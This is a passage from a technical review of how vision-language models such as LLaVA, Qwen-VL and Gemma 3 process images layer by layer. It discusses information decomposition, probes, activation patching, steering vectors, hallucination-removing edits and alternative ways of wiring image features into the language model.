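Averaging probably also makes the image look less informative. If the answer depends on 5 of 576 patches, those patches contribute less than 1% of the average. *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026) found a similar problem in models that read documents. Linear classifiers recovered the answer best from the last position, while those given averaged image states mostly stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. The paper suggests that averaging diluted local details. The causal mask is another likely reason when the image comes before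 the question, because the image states then can't depend on the question.

Wu and colleagues warn against taking the number of bits literally. Their total for LLaVA-1.5 averages 22 bits, although choosing one of the model's 32,000 vocabulary items takes at most 15. Under their redundancy rule, at least one of the two unique parts should be zero, yet both are positive in five of the six question types. They may have applied the rule to each dimension separately and added the results. The turning points are probably more reliable than the percentages, since the turning points were similar across question types and in both models.

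### Estimates from the prediction at each layer

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, applied PID differently. Their sources are always the input image and the input text, and their target is the model's prediction, decoded from each layer with the logit lens. They ran each multiple-choice question three times: normally, with the text embeddings replaced by noise, and with the visual tokens replaced by noise. The noise had the same average and spread as the embeddings it replaced. A small network then estimated the four parts from the three sets of probabilities for the answer letters.

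In LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B, almost no information appeared in the early layers. Language-unique information then rose and leveled off, while synergy rose to a lower peak and fell. In the last layer, language-unique information dropped and synergy rose sharply. Vision-unique information and redundancy stayed small throughout. Qwen2.5-VL-3B followed a similar pattern, but in InternVL3-2B language-unique information kept rising through the last layer.

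In *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 with two other benchmarks. On MMStar, whose questions are meant to require the image, there was again little information in the early layers, text-only information rose in the middle layers, and synergy rose sharply near the output. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, the late rise in synergy was weaker and text-only information remained more important.

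The difference between the benchmarks fits how much their questions depend on the image. When Fang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B without the image, its accuracy fell from 60.7% to 46.5% on MMStar, but only from 54.1% to 52.0% on MMMU. Across the 20 models they tested this way, the largest drop on MMMU was 2.3 points. The pattern held on new questions in the replication, but the replication used the same basic estimator and the logit lens, so it doesn't test whether those tools measure depth correctly.

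Synergy measured at the output, which requires no early decoding, does predict how much a model's accuracy depends on the image. Among the 26 models that Xiu and colleagues compared, those with more synergy lost more accuracy on MMBench without the image, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The correlation was only 0.40 on PMC-VQA, a set of medical questions.

Low synergy doesn't always mean that a model ignored the picture, because the division into four parts can classify a decisive image as something other than synergy. In one example, Gemma 3 4B favoured Vermont when it had only the text. With a map showing Massachusetts, it answered correctly, but the estimated synergy was zero. Xiu and colleagues explain that the visual evidence overrode a mistaken guess from the text instead of combining with it.

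They also retrained LLaVA-1.5 and measured it at eight points during training. Synergy stayed negligible while only the projector was training and rose once the language model began training too. They conclude that the model learns to combine image and text in this second stage. However, Krojer and colleagues' captions show that models with only a trained projector can already describe images, so a model at that point may have usable visual information without expressing it as an answer letter.

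### Probes for grounding, reasoning and answer format

Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, looked for the stages of processing without decoding the answer. They showed models photographs of dogs and asked, "Does this image show an animal? The answer must be always yes or no." At each layer, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, to identify the breed from the last position's state. They then changed the prompt and tested the same probes on new photographs. If a probe's accuracy fell, the new prompt had altered the state at that layer.

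| Change to the prompt | Expected answer | What it is meant to detect |
|---|---|---|
| "image" becomes "picture", or "show" becomes "feature" | Still yes | Where the wording begins to affect the state |
| "animal" becomes "plane" | No | Where the state begins to reflect the decision |
| "yes or no" becomes "1 or 0" | The same decision, written as 1 | Where the model begins preparing the form of the answer |

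The researchers kept only photographs for which the model gave the expected answer to both prompts, so outright mistakes don't explain the differences.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, none of the prompt changes had much effect on the probe's accuracy in layers 1–4. In the middle layers, even replacing "show" with "feature" lowered accuracy, by about 40% at layer 13. From around layer 14, accuracy recovered for prompts with the same answer but stayed low when "plane" replaced "animal". With the new answer format, accuracy rose between layers 12 and 15 and then fell again. Yu and Lee interpret this as the model reaching the same decision in both formats before preparing different output words.

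| Stage | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers) | Qwen2-VL-7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | 1–4 (0.03–0.13) | 1 (0.04) |
| Linking the image to the wording | 5–11 (0.16–0.34) | 2–10 (0.07–0.36) |
| Reasoning about the answer | 12–15 (0.38–0.47) | About 10–20 (0.36–0.71) |
| Preparing the output | From 16 (0.5) | 21–28 (0.75–1) |

LLaVA-NeXT with Llama 3 had nearly the same profile as LLaVA-1.5, despite using about four times as many visual tokens and different training data. Yu and Lee therefore attribute Qwen2-VL's longer reasoning stage to its base language model. The comparison makes this plausible but doesn't isolate the cause, because Qwen2-VL also has a different image encoder and training history. A better test would swap the language model while keeping the encoder and visual training data the same.

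The measurements also don't fully support the names of the stages. A probe trained with one prompt can fail with another because the breed information now lies along a different direction, even if none of it is lost. Training a new probe for each prompt would show whether the information was lost or only changed form. And the model doesn't need the breed to answer whether the picture shows an animal, so the probes track a detail that is present at the last position but that the model may not be using.

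Some visual detail can reach the last position early without contributing much to the answer, which helps reconcile the early probe results with the knockouts. Yu and Lee found some breed information at the last position within the first few layers, but Zhang and colleagues found that blocking that position's direct access to the image hardly affected answers to most question types.

### How synergy can rise after the transfer is over

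The late jump in synergy seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that visual information enters the question positions in the first part of the model. It also seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' low synergy at the end. The dog-and-cat test shows how all three results could be true of the same model:

| What has happened so far | PID with each layer's states as sources | PID with each layer's prediction as target |
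|---|---|---|
| The question positions have not collected the colour | 1 bit of synergy | 0 bits |
| The question positions contain the answer, but the decoded prediction doesn't | 1 bit language-unique | 0 bits |
| The decoded prediction contains the answer | 1 bit language-unique | 1 bit of synergy |

With the second kind of PID, synergy measures whether the decoded prediction depends on the combination of image and question. The model may have combined them many layers earlier, and the last layer might only turn the result towards the unembedding row for the right letter.

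Evidence from LLaVA-1.5 supports this explanation. *Find the Fungible* (2026) compared keeping the visual tokens best suited to the current answer with keeping tokens suited to other questions about the same image. On RefCOCO, the advantage of the better-suited tokens fell towards zero near layer 16 of 32 in the 7B model (relative depth 0.5) and layer 18 of 40 in the 13B model (0.45). By then, the text positions probably held most of the information about the object needed for the answer. The model depended on image regions containing writing until later layers, so the transfer ends at different depths for different tasks.

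Signs of the answer also appear before the last layer. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) tracked the margin between competing answers in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The margins for questions the model got right and those it got wrong began to separate at layer 21 (counting from 0) and were furthest apart at layer 24. But the largest single increase in the margin, 9.2, came at layer 31, the last layer. That increase came mostly from the feed-forward computation, which can't bring in new information from the image.

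How Xiu and colleagues handle uncertain predictions can make the final jump look even sharper. If the probabilities of the answer letters add up to less than 0.3, their method treats the model as having no preference and assigns each letter 25%. Suppose the probabilities of A, B, C and D just before the last layer are 0.20, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. They total 0.26, so A is assigned 25% even though it is ten times as likely as any other letter. If the last layer raises A to 0.25 and leaves the others unchanged, the total becomes 0.31 and A is assigned 81%. A small change in the state could therefore produce a large change in the estimated information.

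This rule adds to a known weakness of the logit lens, which can miss content in early layers that isn't yet in the output layer's coordinates. An estimate of zero in those layers means that the decoded answer letters show no measurable dependence on the inputs. The last position may still contain visual information, and other positions may contain much more. Xiu and colleagues left Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B out of their layer-by-layer analysis because the logit lens gave no meaningful intermediate predictions for them. But Long and colleagues compared states directly in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and could detect the image's growing effect on the last position from layers 18–20 of 28.

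## Moving and editing representations at chosen layers

The logit lens and the information measures estimate when the image begins to affect a prediction, but they leave the model's states unchanged. In other experiments, researchers replace or edit a state at a chosen layer and check whether the answer changes. The outcome depends on where the model represents the concept, but also on which positions they edit and how many layers follow the edited one.

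### How activation patching works

The copying test that Salazar and colleagues used is a form of activation patching, which researchers can also apply at a single layer. Suppose one photograph shows a yellow banana, another shows the same banana in blue, and the question asks for its colour. A test of layer 10 has four steps:

1. Run the model on the yellow banana and save the states after layer 10.
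2. Run it on the blue banana. For both runs, calculate M, the score for "yellow" minus the score for "blue".
3. Run it on the blue banana again, but after layer 10 replace the states at some positions with the saved ones. The later layers continue from this mixture.
4. Calculate how much of the difference between the two photographs the replacement restored:

restored share = (M_patched − M_blue) / (M_yellow − M_blue)

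If M is 4 for the yellow banana, −2 for the blue one, and 1 after the replacement, copying the states restored half of the difference.

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses noise instead of a second photograph. It adds enough noise to the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time. This works for any image, but the noise can put the model in states that never occur in normal use.

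The method is expensive because every measurement needs another full run, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out. Testing each position and layer separately for a 596-token prompt in LLaVA-1.5-7B would take 32 × 596 = 19,072 runs. Attribution patching estimates all these effects together. It multiplies the difference between the two runs by g, the sensitivity of the output to each number in the state:

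estimated effect = |Σ g_d (a_d^clean − a_d^corrupted)|, summed over the dimensions d

One backward pass through the model gives g for every component. The estimate assumes that the output changes in proportion to the change in the state, so it is least reliable when the change in the state is large.

The choice of positions matters as much as the choice of layer. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) patched nine models, using 100 pairs like the two bananas for each. When they replaced the states at every position, 60–84% of the answers changed from the colour in the altered picture to the usual one. They take this as evidence that the chosen layer affects the decision. But replacing every position at any layer would reproduce the run on the ordinary photograph, because the states after one layer determine everything later layers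 compute.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, copying only the visual states changed 77 of the 100 answers, while copying only the text states changed one, so the colour still had to come from the visual positions at the tested layer. In Qwen2-VL-7B, copying only the visual states changed 57 answers, compared with 82 for copying all positions, so some of the information had probably reached the text by that layer.

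Replacing only the state at the last position changed at most 1% of answers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that this method, which is standard for text models, fails in vision-language models, but the result depends on the layer. Replacing that state after the final layer would replace the whole prediction, whereas at the layers they chose, information about the original colour could still reach the last position from the image.

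Salazar and colleagues also patched one layer at a time. For questions about relative position, the states that determined the answer were first at the image positions, then at the question and finally at the last position, in both Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3.5-4B. For naming objects, the answer again did not depend on the states at the question positions. Patching three neighbouring layers at once in Qwen3-VL gave the same routes, so the result doesn't seem to arise because single-layer patching misses information spread over several layers.

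### Different components for the same task

Patching can also show whether a model uses the same parts to process images and text. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) made text and image versions of five tasks. In the counting task, for example, the model received either a list such as "book tree book cup" or a picture of the objects. The table gives accuracy in percent, with text first and images second.

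| Task | Example question | Qwen2-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | How many trees are there? | 79.3 / 70.9 | 49.3 / 66.1 | 89.3 / 73.4 |
| Arithmetic | What is 56 + 14? | 99.2 / 67.6 | 25.7 / 22.7 | 99.0 / 87.5 |
| Ordering | What colour is the third object from the left? | 86.8 / 74.2 | 77.4 / 80.6 | 76.1 / 46.0 |
| Factual recall | What sport does this athlete play? | 73.5 / 68.1 | 83.4 / 45.0 | 80.7 / 66.5 |
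| Sentiment | Is this scene happy, sad or neutral? | 97.4 / 92.6 | 98.3 / 69.7 | 98.7 / 92.6 |

The models did better with text than with images in 13 of the 15 comparisons. To find out why, the group looked for each task's circuit, the smallest set of components that can largely perform the task on its own. A component is an attention head, or one neuron of a feed-forward layer, at a particular position. They ranked components by attribution patching and added the highest-ranked ones until the circuit preserved at least 80% of the model's preference for the right answer. All other components received activations from a prompt with a different answer. On average, the text circuits contained 7% of the components and the image circuits 15%, partly because images occupy more positions.

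They then measured overlap as the shared components divided by all components in either circuit, and corrected it for chance with the same formula as Cohen's kappa. If two circuits overlap by 30% and random circuits of the same sizes overlap by 20%, the corrected figure is 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%. The corrected overlap averaged 18% across all tasks and models. It was close to zero at the positions of the image or the text describing it, 12% at the question and 38% at the last position. Even at the question, which has nearly the same wording in both versions, the two circuits consisted mostly of different heads and neurons.

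Different components can still do the same job, so Nikankin and colleagues swapped components between the image and text circuits. The circuits worked almost as well after they swapped the components that process the question, or those at the last position. But when they swapped the components that process the image with those that process its text equivalent, performance fell to the level of random components. The main functional difference is therefore at the positions that hold the image or its text equivalent, before that content moves to the question positions.

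### Feeding later visual states back into earlier layers

Nikankin and colleagues next compared each visual state with the states of the matching text at the same layer and took the highest cosine similarity. The average of these maxima rose with depth, but mostly after the question positions had collected the relevant information from the image. If visual states become useful too late, making the later-layer states available at earlier layers should help.

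In back-patching, the researchers run the model once, save the visual states from a late layer, and run it again with those states replacing the ones at an earlier layer. The question positions can then attend to more developed visual states in the layers where they normally collect information. Ghosh and colleagues did the opposite, combining visual states from earlier layers with text states from later ones.

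Back-patching raised accuracy on the image tasks by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the gap with text. The best distance varied widely. Counting in Gemma 3 improved most when states moved from layer 36 of 48 to layer 5 (relative depth 0.75 to 0.10), while the best move in Qwen2-VL was only from layer 20 of 28 to layer 15 (0.71 to 0.54). Accuracy also rose by 3.2 to 4.6 points on 3,000 questions from VQAv2, so the gain isn't limited to the specially written tasks. The reported gains in both tests come from the best of many layer combinations, so they are probably somewhat too high if the researchers chose the layers on the same questions they used to measure accuracy.

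Back-patching also gives the model extra computation, since some layers process the image twice. As a control, the researchers back-patched the text versions, whose content is already in words. In about 79% of the settings, the gain was smaller for text than for images. This supports their explanation that resemblance to text causes the improvement, but text often had less room to improve. Qwen2-VL already answered 99.2% of the text arithmetic questions correctly, so extra computation could hardly have raised that score.

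Repeating the back-patching lowered accuracy in all but one combination of task and model. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that repeated patching produces states too unlike those the model encountered in training. Factual recall also gained little in Qwen2-VL and Gemma 3, and there the text control often gained more. The researchers suspect that identifying a pictured person or landmark requires more processing at the question positions, which back-patching the image doesn't provide directly.

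### Recognising an entity too late to recall facts about it

Factual recall depends on the order of the layers. Earlier research on text models found that feed-forward layers near the start retrieve facts when they process a name, such as "Argentina" for "Perito Moreno Glacier". Each position passes through each layer only once, so if a model identifies the glacier in a photograph only at layer 15, the early layers have already run and can't use its identity to retrieve facts.

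*Hopping Too Late* (2024) found the same problem in text models answering two-step questions, such as naming the mother of the inventor of the transistor. The lower layers identified the inventor, but the remaining layers sometimes couldn't retrieve the next fact. Feeding a later layer's hidden state back into an earlier layer often produced the right answer, which suggests the model had run out of layers suited to retrieving that fact.

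In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested whether this explains errors about pictured entities. They compared 14 vision-language models with their text-only counterparts, or with the same model given the entity's name instead of its picture. They first asked the vision-language model to name the entity in each picture and discarded any picture it misidentified. Each comparison used 1,000 of the remaining questions, drawn from a set of 15,000 about Wikipedia images. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for nine of the models, including results when they reasoned before answering.

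| Model | Name in text | Picture | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Pixtral Large (124B) | 68 | 56 | 72 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49 | 53 | 52 | 56 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
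| Gemma 3 27B | 46 | 46 | 53 | 57 |

Eleven of the 14 models did worse with pictures. Both sizes of Gemma 3 showed no loss, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did better. Some of the losses, such as the two points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, are small enough to be chance. The comparison for LLaVA-1.5 is also flawed because its text counterpart was Llama 2 Chat, but LLaVA-1.5 contains Vicuna, a related model with different training. This mismatch can't explain the whole effect, because LLaVA-MORE lost almost half of its accuracy compared with the Llama 3.1 model it was built on.

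Attribution patching showed a difference between the models with large and small losses. In the text models, recall depended on the early layers at the entity's name and the middle-to-late layers at the last position. In the three LLaVA models, only the last position mattered. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the last position and the early layers both mattered, but the early layers acted on the image instead of the name. This is compatible with the low overlap that Nikankin et al. found in Gemma 3, because they compared individual neurons and heads, and the model can use the same layers for names and pictures but different neurons within them.

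Venhoff and colleagues tested whether the missing early step causes the errors. For each LLaVA model, they took 100 questions that it got wrong but its text counterpart got right. They ran the text model on the entity's name, saved its early feed-forward outputs and copied them into the LLaVA model. Because an image has no position that corresponds to the name, they used gradients to choose the position where the copied outputs were predicted to most favour the text model's answer. On average, this corrected 35% of the errors, compared with 16% for copying to random positions and 13% for back-patching the visual states.

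The 35% result shows that LLaVA models can use early factual outputs when they receive them. It doesn't show that the image's identity arrives late, because the copied outputs may already contain facts such as the glacier's country. The researchers also chose the positions for their expected effect and reported the best range of layers. Both choices raise the result, though about half of it remains with random positions.

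The evidence on timing comes from linear probes trained to identify 50 kinds of object. Their accuracy in the three LLaVA models was poor in early layers and rose sharply in the middle-to-late ones, but was high throughout Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. However, the probes used the average state at the question positions, so they show only when the object's identity became readable there. The image positions could have held it earlier.

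In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a related model, the image positions did hold much of this information. Rajaram and colleagues trained probes on the average visual state to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes. Throughout the language model, the probes were about as accurate as classifiers trained on the output of strong image encoders. ImageNet classes are broader than individual glaciers or athletes, so the two tests aren't directly comparable. Still, part of the delay may come from moving the identity to the question or changing its form, rather than from recognising it. That would explain why back-patching the visual states did no better than copying to random positions.

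The results with reasoning fit the group's account better. When the model writes the entity's name, the name becomes a new text token and passes through the early layers. Reasoning closed the gap for both Pixtral models and more than half of it for LLaVA-1.5-13B. It didn't help LLaVA-1.5-7B, which the group attributes to badly structured answers.

Venhoff and colleagues attribute the exceptions to extensive training on images, since Gemma 3 learned from images and text together and Qwen2.5-VL's multimodal training covered more than four trillion tokens. But other models trained on both from the beginning, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, still lost about four points. The comparison also can't separate the amount of training from other differences between these models.

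### Which layers respond best to steering

Patching copies a whole state, so it can change many things about the picture at once. Steering changes the state along a single direction. To build a steering vector for "cat", researchers collect N pairs of images with and without a cat and average the difference between their states at layer l:

v_l = (1/N) Σ (h_l(with cat) − h_l(without cat))

Researchers then add the vector v_l to the state h_l for a new image, giving h′_l = h_l + αv_l, where α sets the strength. If the model now mentions a cat, the vector can affect its output.

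Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, added concept vectors at every layer of six models. They computed each vector from 100 image pairs, using the states at the last position, and kept the scaling factor α at 1, so the added vector was as long as the average natural difference between paired states. In one example, adding "fish" to a photograph of fruit made the model describe a glass that appeared to contain a fish.

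The table shows how often steering worked at the best layer, as judged by GPT-4o. The number in brackets measures how evenly success was spread across layers, from 0 (success at only one layer) to 1 (equal success at every layer).

| Model | Entities | Visual styles | Emotions | Abstract concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64% (0.05) | 22% (0.25) | 79% (0.23) | 24% (0.42) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% (0.09) | 29% (0.16) | 56% (0.53) | 17% (0.30) |
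| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65% (0.08) | 56% (0.16) | 67% (0.27) | 16% (0.41) |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 40% (0.09) | 12% (0.49) | 73% (0.39) | 28% (0.73) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60% (0.01) | 15% (0.52) | 90% (0.31) | 30% (0.31) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64% (0.10) | 20% (0.44) | 87% (0.31) | 36% (0.41) |

In every model, adding entities such as cats and apples had an effect in only a few layers, while adding abstract concepts such as justice had a weak effect over a wider range. The group also found the layer where each example's description came closest to the added concept. In Gemma 3, adding emotions worked best in the middle layers and adding abstract concepts worked best near the end, while the best layers for visual styles were spread widely. The patterns were similar in the two sizes of Gemma 3 but differed considerably between model families.

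Entities in Gemma 3 had two peaks, at layers 19 and 33. The paper calls the second peak final, so these numbers seem to refer to the 4B model, whose 34 layers would be numbered 0 to 33. The peaks would then be at relative depths of about 0.6 and 1. Deng and colleagues found no clear difference in meaning between the words that peaked at each layer, and the steering vectors of the two groups also overlapped. They suggest that the model recognises some entities in the middle layers and then discards or compresses them, while it keeps strengthening others until the end.

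A simpler possible explanation for the late peak is that a vector added at the last position at the end of the model changes the word scores almost directly, so it can make the model write "cat" without further processing. Layers 19 and 33 may therefore be good places to influence the next word, and the image positions may represent the entity at quite different layers.

Raising a word's score wasn't always enough to make the model use it. Entity scores rose most with a plain white image, but the model mentioned the added entity more often with a natural scene. Deng and colleagues suggest that the rest of the model suppresses a concept that doesn't fit the image.

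They also subtracted the vectors from pictures containing the entity. The models then mentioned it much less often, especially after edits in deeper layers, yet the score for its name rose sharply. The group attributes this to cross-attention layers bringing the entity back from the image encoder. Models that concatenate image and text tokens have no such layers, but ordinary attention to the visual positions could have a similar effect.

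### Removing objects that aren't in the picture

Editing the visual positions themselves can correct some descriptions. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, tried to remove objects that models mention but that aren't in the picture. Their method, ProjectAway, takes the state t for the object's name from a text-only run. For every visual state h with a positive dot product with t, it calculates

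h′ = h − α (h·t / ‖t‖²) t

With α = 1, the edit removes exactly the part of h that points along t. For LLaVA-1.5-7B the group used α = 3.5, which suppresses the object more strongly than removing that part would. For example, if t = (1, 0) and h = (2, 3), using α = 3.5 gives (−5, 3), so the state now points away from the object's name.

Jiang and colleagues applied the edit to 5,000 COCO photographs, removing one mentioned object at a time. In LLaVA-1.5, 86.0% of the hallucinated objects disappeared from the captions, compared with only 6.9% of the real ones. In InstructBLIP, whose language model stays frozen, the figures were 83.3% and 16.2%. General damage to the states would probably have removed more of the real objects, so the edit is fairly selective. Jiang and colleagues conclude that hallucinated objects are represented more weakly in the visual states.

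To find hallucinations, the group flagged an object as hallucinated if the logit lens gave its name a low probability at every visual position and layer. Compared with a standard decoding method, removing these objects reduced hallucinated objects on 500 new photographs from 583 to 444 in LLaVA-1.5 (23.8%) and from 564 to 419 in InstructBLIP (25.7%).

The best layers for the edit were very different in the two models. In LLaVA-1.5, the edit worked best on visual states at layer 19 of 32 (relative depth 0.59), with the text state from layer 21. In InstructBLIP, it worked best at layer 1, with the text state from layer 2. The search excluded every pair of layers that reduced the number of real objects in the captions. An edit at an earlier layer in LLaVA-1.5 might therefore change the captions more but be excluded because it also removes real objects.

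### The best layer for steering need not be where the concept sits

The experiment with blue bananas shows most clearly that the layer where a colour becomes readable may not be the best layer to edit. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used the logit lens at the last token position to find where the visible colour overtakes the usual one. In InternVL2-8B, this happened at layer 21 of 32 on average (relative depth 0.66). They then computed the average difference between the hidden states for altered and ordinary pictures, and added it to the states at all positions. At layer 3 (0.09), this raised the share of correct colours from 83.6% to 87.0%, and a version using a sparse autoencoder raised it to 87.4%. At layer 26 (0.81), neither method raised it by more than 0.3 percentage points.

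These differences are small. On the 293 test pictures, the simple edit at layer 3 corrected 16 answers and spoiled 6. But the direction of the result makes sense, because an early edit can still influence the decision, while a late one has to change a decision the model has largely made. An answer can become visible well after the layer where an edit has the most influence.

Rajaram and colleagues found a similar pattern in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. They built steering vectors for 50 pairs of ImageNet classes and added them only at the image positions. Edits of the same size worked better in earlier layers. When they steered the representation of a picture of hay bales towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, so the edit changed the main object but kept the outdoor setting.

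Their probes could identify the classes throughout the model, even though late edits had a weaker effect. This is probably because the text positions had already received much of the image information they use. VISTA also edited image patches, and only in the first two or three layers.

Rajaram and colleagues tested whether late visual states still mattered by setting all visual states to zero at one layer at a time. After layer 12 of 32 (0.38), this hardly affected how coherent the descriptions were. But coherence measures whether the text is well formed, not whether it matches the image. The ProjectAway edits at layer 19 in LLaVA-1.5 changed which objects the captions mentioned, so visual states can still affect a description in the second half of a similar model.

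The type of change in the answer also matters, because an edit can turn "yes" into "no", or a count of one into zero, by destroying the evidence for an object. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that even random vectors could sometimes do this if they were large enough, so it limited all edits to strengths at which random vectors did not have this effect. Without a control like this, the layer that looks best for removing a concept may only be the one where edits do the most damage.

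## Training the same model with different wiring

Almost every result so far comes from models that place visual tokens in the input sequence, so these results can't show which findings depend on that choice. Comparing existing models doesn't help much, because LLaVA, Gemma and Qwen also differ in training data, vision encoder and size. A better test is to train the same model several times and change only how the image is fed into the language model.

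### Supplying an image without visual positions

The best-known alternative to concatenation comes from Flamingo, a 2022 model from DeepMind. The sequence inside its language model contains only text, and new cross-attention blocks between the existing layers let text positions attend to the image. If h_l holds the text states and Z_l the image features prepared for layer l, the block computes

h′_l = h_l + tanh(α_l) · CA(h_l, Z_l, Z_l)

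h″_l = h′_l + tanh(β_l) · FFN(h′_l)

CA is attention with queries from the text and keys and values from the image, and FFN is a new feed-forward layer. The gates α_l and β_l start at zero, and since tanh(0) = 0, the model initially behaves exactly like the text model it came from. Training then moves the gates away from zero, and afterwards each gate is a fixed number, the same for every image and question.

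A simpler variant uses the attention that the language model already has. At every layer, it adds image features to the keys and values but not to the queries:

h′_l = Attn(h_l, [Z_l; h_l], [Z_l; h_l])

As in LLaVA, text positions attend to image and text together. But the image features have no queries, so they can't collect information from each other, and no feed-forward layer processes them. The next layer receives a new set of image features, Z_(l+1), from its own small connector network.

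| Wiring | Do visual vectors carry over to the next layer? | Can patches attend to each other in the language model? | What each layer needs for the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | Yes | Yes | Nothing new |
| Gated cross-attention | No | No | A connector and a new block |
| Keys and values only | No | No | A connector |

With 576 visual tokens and a 20-token question, each head in a concatenated model has 177,906 attention links. The two alternatives keep only the 11,730 links that start from text tokens, or 6.6%.

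Neither alternative has visual positions, so many layer-wise tools have no visual hidden states to track from layer to layer. Researchers can multiply Z_10 and Z_11 by the unembedding, but any difference between the results shows only that the two connectors differ. Tools for text positions still work. Researchers can also easily remove the image from one cross-attention block by setting α_l to zero, or do the same in the key-value version with a −∞ entry in the mask. The limit on LLaVA's last layer doesn't apply to either alternative, because the last layer attends directly to its own image features, which can therefore affect the answer and receive a training signal.

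### The same data, encoder and language models

In *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, Suharitdamrong et al. (2026) trained all three wirings on the same data with the same settings. They used Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion, and the SigLIP 2 image encoder. They first trained the connectors, and any new cross-attention blocks, on 558,000 image-caption pairs. They then trained the whole model, including the encoder, on about 700,000 instruction examples. They also trained a version of each of the two smaller Qwen models on 1.6 million examples that included video. Flamingo itself kept its language model frozen and compressed its image features, so the experiment tests Flamingo's wiring but not its full design.

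Concatenation gave the best overall results at every size and with both training sets. The key-value version followed closely and sometimes did better on individual tests, while gated cross-attention was far behind. Concatenation's advantage was largest on video and on reading text in images, where both alternatives did much worse.

Suharitdamrong and colleagues attribute this to attention between patches. A word on a sign can span several patches, and in a concatenated model, attention can combine the information in them. When Fan and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 without this attention, the model became much worse at locating objects, which supports the general idea.

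The group also removed documents, charts and other text-heavy images from the instruction data, which left about 500,000 examples. The concatenated models got worse on nearly every benchmark, including general ones. The other models had mixed results and improved on several tests. So concatenated models seem to learn something from text-heavy images that helps them with other images. Removing 200,000 random examples instead would show how much of the decline came from training on fewer examples.

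All the models made the same number of passes through the data, but the concatenated models used far more computation per example because they process every visual token in every attention and feed-forward layer. With equal computation, the alternatives could train for longer, which Suharitdamrong and colleagues acknowledge might narrow the gap. Part of the concatenated models' advantage on text and video may therefore come from the extra computation rather than the wiring.

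### Smooth change under concatenation, jumps without it

Most of the group's analyses of individual layers use only the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on the 700,000 examples. To measure how the visual vectors change with depth, the researchers used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the relationships among tokens at two layers. Let X and Y hold the states of the same tokens at those layers, one token per row. Then

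K = XXᵀ, L = YYᵀ, CKA = tr(K̃L̃) / √(tr(K̃K̃) · tr(L̃L̃))

where the tilde means that the states' average has been subtracted first. Each entry of K is the dot product of two tokens, so the matrix records which tokens are alike.

Suppose a picture has four patches: dog on the left, dog on the right, grass on the left and grass on the right. If one layer separates dog from grass with the values (1, 1, −1, −1), and a later layer stores double those values in another dimension, CKA is 1. If the later layer instead separates left from right, with (1, −1, 1, −1), CKA is 0. CKA therefore ignores rotations and overall scale, but a few tokens with very large norms can still dominate it.

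On charts, the visual states of the concatenated model changed smoothly from layer to layer, with most of the change in the later layers. Its text states changed most in the early layers. In the other two models, the visual states changed abruptly between layers even though the text states changed smoothly.

Much of this contrast follows from the wiring. A concatenated model adds each update to the previous state, so neighbouring layers tend to have similar states, while the alternatives have no such link between Z_10 and Z_11. The jumps still imply that the connectors must supply differently organised features, not just the same features in different coordinates, since CKA ignores rotations. But the jumps don't show that these models fail to develop visual concepts gradually, because any gradual development would have to happen at text positions, where the states did change smoothly.

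The late change in the concatenated model seems to conflict with the early stabilisation that Ghosh and colleagues found. But CKA, unlike their measures, would detect tokens exchanging places within the set of visual states. Both results could be right, either because such exchanges occurred or because the two studies used different models.

### Differences between neighbouring patches

To find out what the visual vectors contain, the group arranged them in their original grid and applied a Fourier transform, which describes how the values vary across the picture as a sum of waves. Low frequencies represent gradual changes across the image, and high frequencies represent differences between neighbouring patches. The measure is

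relative log amplitude = log A_high − log A_low

where A_high and A_low are the amplitudes at the highest and lowest frequencies. For a row of four patches with the values 5, 1, 5, 1, the amplitudes are 8 and 12, which gives −0.41. For 4, 2, 4, 2, they are 4 and 12, which gives −1.10. A higher number therefore means that neighbours differ more.

The concatenated model had the highest values. They rose through the early and middle layers and fell sharply near the end, and at almost every layer they were higher for documents and charts than for ordinary photographs. The other models' values didn't differ in this way between the two kinds of image.

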